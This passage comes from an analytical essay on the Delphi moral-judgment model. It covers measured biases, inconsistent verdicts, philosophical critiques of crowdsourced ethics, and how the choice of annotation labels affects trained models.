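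If Delphi describes public opinion, it should be less certain about issues that divide the public. Rystrøm measured division as

contention = 4 × *y* × (1 − *y*),

where *y* is the share of people who say yes. This is 1 for an even split and 0.36 for a split of 90 to 10. Contention had no detectable relationship with Delphi's uncertainty. Most of its answers were confident, whether or not the public agreed.

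Rystrøm then calculated how close Delphi came to each party's supporters:

alignment = 1 − |share of the group saying yes − Delphi's probability of yes|.

Delphi's alignment with Democrats was 0.11 higher than its alignment with ISideWith's users as a whole, and its alignment with Republicans was 0.14 lower. Some of this difference could come from overconfidence. Suppose 90% of Democrats, 60% of all users and 30% of Republicans favor a policy. If Delphi gives "yes" a probability of 100%, its alignment is 0.9 with Democrats, 0.6 with all users and 0.3 with Republicans. If it gave 60%, matching the share of all users, its alignment with each party would be 0.7. A model that always gives the majority's answer with full confidence will look partisan whenever one party supplies most of that majority. Rystrøm also warns that ISideWith's users probably don't represent the country.

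Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi against the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a standard that no annotator had written. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's verdicts contradicted 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The rate was 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class and zero for those defined by gender or sexual orientation.

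When the statements said that people *should have* each right, disagreement fell to 0.2%. A statement that homeless people have a certain right could also be read as a claim about how the world treats them, so some of the original errors may have been accurate reports of injustice. However, agreement is the correct answer to every statement, so a model that agreed with everything would get a perfect score. Adding statements about rights that nobody has, such as a right to own slaves, would fix this.

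To reduce the errors, Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 queries from the public website, many about race, gender and other identities, and had annotators correct Delphi's answers. Answers from the retrained model, Delphi+, conflicted with 0.7% of the original statements. Delphi+ improved most on wealth and class, where the rate fell from 6.1% to 2.0%, though errors about religious groups rose slightly.

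### Drums, cats and sums of money

Small changes in wording could also reverse Delphi's answers. Jiang and colleagues report that it labeled practicing drums acceptable at 12:00 and 12:15 in the afternoon but rude at 12:30. It labeled torturing a cat "in secret" cruel, but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" okay. Delphi therefore failed the test of giving the same verdict to two descriptions of the same events. It also labeled genocide acceptable "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues suggest that harmless phrases which usually accompany good acts sometimes outweighed the act being judged.

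In an article for the Carnegie Council, Colin Allen and Brett Karlan asked Delphi about spending money on Christmas presents for one's own children. It rated $15 as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. An early version also gave a negative verdict on mashing potatoes violently to feed one's children, presumably because annotators had condemned violence many times but never had reason to mention mashing potatoes.

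People found most of these failures by looking for them, so the examples don't show how often Delphi is wrong in ordinary use. They do help explain how Delphi could score 92.8% on Norm Bank's test examples and still be unreliable. Those test examples resemble the training examples, but the public could ask about anything.

### The case against Delphi, premise by premise

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that such a system would be "unsafe at any accuracy". Their main argument has four premises:

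1. Norm Bank mixes moral judgments with judgments of other kinds.
2. A model that averages over people's judgments reflects the majority.
3. The majority can be wrong.
4. A system that answers "It's wrong" is telling people how to act, whatever its developers intended.

If all four are true, Delphi presents a majority's opinions as moral verdicts, even when those opinions aren't about morality. Talat and colleagues add that people who disagree with a verdict cannot argue with it, although societies revise their morals through argument.

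Examples of non-moral judgments are easy to find. Delphi rated drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy. Its output was "you shouldn't" both for drinking coffee if you're Mormon, which is a religious rule, and for drinking coffee if you're pregnant, which is health advice. In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues defend an inclusive approach by citing psychologists who see no coherent distinction between moral norms and social conventions. That defense is reasonable for table manners, given how shaky the distinction is, but it doesn't cover the soy milk example, which breaks neither a moral norm nor a convention. The ketchup verdict also suggests that a model trained to put rudeness, imprudence and cruelty under one negative label may treat mere oddness as wrong too.

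Talat and colleagues use a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox to explain why averages are a poor guide to morality. The average guess came very close, but an ox has a weight that anyone can check. Jiang and colleagues use a similar example, guessing the number of marbles in a jar, to show how someone who believes in objective moral truth might defend crowdsourcing, but they don't commit to that view.

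The marble defense needs more than a moral truth. Suppose there is a true value *t*, and each person's judgment is

*xᵢ* = *t* + *b* + *eᵢ*,

where *b* is a bias that everyone shares and *eᵢ* is a personal error that averages zero. As the number of people grows, independent personal errors cancel out and the average approaches *t* + *b*. The shared bias is still there after 1.7 million judgments. Talat and colleagues give prejudice against Roma people as an example, since in parts of Europe most people hold it.

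Delphi shows users only its likeliest answer, not an average, which hides the minority view just as a majority label does. On abortion, according to Fraser and colleagues, an early version answered "It's murder" and a later one "It's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew poll, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal. Neither answer reflects that split, and American opinion had not reversed between the two versions.

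Jiang and colleagues accept that majorities can be wrong. In reply, they present Delphi as a large-scale version of the political philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to find moral principles by looking for patterns in people's judgments of particular cases. Rawls later argued that people must also use principles of justice to correct their judgments. Adjusting each to fit the other is called reflective equilibrium.

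Delphi follows even Rawls's 1951 procedure only loosely. Rawls wanted the considered judgments of competent judges, meaning informed and reasonable people who had thought a case through, but many of Norm Bank's judgments are annotators' reactions to a single line of text.

A further system, Delphi-Hybrid, includes the correcting principles. It splits a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole, and adds verdicts from ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". A program then looks for the set of verdicts with the fewest contradictions. For "mass genocide for greater good", the system rates "achieve a greater good" as positive and "mass genocide" as negative, and its final verdict is negative. Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on hostile questions from the public website and 2.0% less accurate on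 Norm Bank.

The loss on Norm Bank is hard to interpret. If Gert's rules correct the annotators' mistakes, agreement with the annotators should fall, and you can't tell a correction from an error using a score based on their labels. Somebody also has to choose the rules. Jiang and colleagues trained the system on examples partly to keep their own values out of it as far as possible. Once they add Gert's rules, the system's verdicts depend partly on whether those rules are right, and asking more people for verdicts can't settle that.

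### Reporting a norm and issuing one

The most disputed premise is that Delphi prescribes conduct. Jiang and colleagues answer that it is a descriptive model and compare it to the World Values Survey, which has reported people's moral views by country since 1981 without endorsing them. They warn users not to take advice from Delphi, but concede that people may treat it as an authority anyway.

The comparison with a survey fails because Delphi's answers take a different form. A survey reports who answered and how they split. "It's rude" reports neither, and a person would use the same words to condemn something. A developer could have programmed Delphi to give descriptive judgments instead, such as "Most of the American annotators would probably call this rude."

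Talat and colleagues go further and argue that providing an ethical judgment is normative in any context. This seems too strong. A guidebook writer can tell travelers that people in India consider it offensive to eat with the left hand, without telling anyone at home to stop doing so. (Delphi wrongly labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal.) Whether a moral label prescribes anything depends on how it is worded and how people use it.

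Jiang and colleagues' own experiments count against them on how Delphi is used. In one, a language model wrote five possible next sentences for a story. Delphi scored each version by subtracting its probability of "bad" from its probability of "good", and the program generally kept the highest-scoring one. Other teams have used Delphi to steer the actions of players in text-based games. In both cases, Delphi is used prescriptively in any ordinary sense, because its score determines what another system does rather than giving people information about American annotators that they might consider and reject. This may be sensible in a children's story, but it needs a reason beyond that annotators would approve.

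The 2025 version describes Delphi more narrowly than the preprint does, as a system "trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants". The evidence can support that claim. But the paper still calls Norm Bank a moral textbook, and a textbook normally contains what its readers ought to learn.

Talat and colleagues also object that a model built from conflicting judgments will contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues reply, correctly, that moral philosophy usually begins with conflicting intuitions and works toward consistent principles. But they acknowledge that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies as these philosophical theories require, and its answers about scripture and tradition confirm this.

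A last objection concerns responsibility. A commenter who writes YTA can defend or withdraw the verdict, but the annotators behind Delphi never saw the new situations and don't know how the system combined their answers. Jiang and colleagues say that humans should decide whether and how to use such a system, which leaves the responsibility with whoever deploys it. That answer is workable for a research demonstration, but it is harder to apply when the verdict is hidden inside another product and the person affected never learns that there was one.

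### When a label answers a different question

Whatever one thinks of prescription, a label can mislead because the annotator answered a different question. Balagopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this by comparing judgments of facts with judgments about whether someone had broken a rule.

*Judging facts, judging norms* uses four invented codes of conduct: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. The items to be judged were photographs for the first three codes and short texts for the last. The paper reduces each code to three factual features. Some people reported only whether an item had those features, and the researchers worked out from their reports whether it broke the code. Others judged directly whether the item broke the code.

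Models trained on the factual labels gave significantly different judgments from models trained on direct ones, and the choice of label could affect performance more than the size of the dataset did. Community Jameel's *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?* reports that the models trained on factual labels found more violations. In principle, the two methods should give the same result, because if a building bans aggressive dogs, a photograph of an aggressive dog shows a violation. But people who know they are accusing someone may want stronger evidence, or may make allowances that the written rule doesn't mention.

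Balagopalan and colleagues call a label "descriptive" when it records a fact, such as whether a dog looks aggressive, while Jiang and colleagues use the word for labels that record what people consider wrong. An annotator who writes "It's rude to run a blender at 5am" is judging conduct, so the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues doesn't show that the rules in Norm Bank are too harsh.

Jiang and colleagues took Delphi's good, discretionary and bad labels for actions in Social Chemistry 101 from that dataset's ratings of social judgment. Those ratings describe a rule's wording, not the annotator's own view. Norm Bank nevertheless uses them as moral labels for the act. The labels for claims are supposed to show whether society in general agrees, but a rule gets "agree" because one annotator wrote it, and its reversed copy gets "disagree".

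The Social Bias Inference Corpus raises a similar problem. Its annotators marked whether online posts were offensive. Jiang and colleagues turned each post into the act of saying it and gave that act a moral label. Offensiveness and wrongness usually match, but a witness who repeats a slur in court says something offensive without doing anything wrong.

A developer who reuses labels should therefore check what question the annotators answered and what they knew about its purpose. It is safest to collect new labels for the question the model will be used to answer. A University of Toronto account of the study likewise suggests labeling the value judgment itself. If that costs too much for the whole dataset, a few hundred new labels would show how far off the old ones are. For AITA, developers should not assume that facts such as "raised his voice" and "broke a promise" add up to YTA. If the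 results from dress codes and dogs carry over, a model trained on that assumption would blame more narrators than the forum does.

Better labels would improve a model's forecast of how people apply a rule, but they would not show that the rule is good. Newer research has the same limit even when it doesn't use recorded verdicts. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can work out a norm by interacting with others. Seven agents faced 50 norms over 200 steps each, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored how accurately they described the norm at every step. The researchers set the norms, so each description is scored against a definite right answer instead of a majority's opinion, but an agent could still get full marks for accurately describing a cruel norm.

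The researchers also asked 30 people to check a sample of the scores, and these people generally agreed with the model. But they saw each score and the model's reasons before giving their own opinion. The annotators who corrected Delphi's answers for Delphi+ also saw those answers first. In both cases, people may have accepted answers they would not have given themselves. Having some of them answer before seeing the model's output would show how often that happens.
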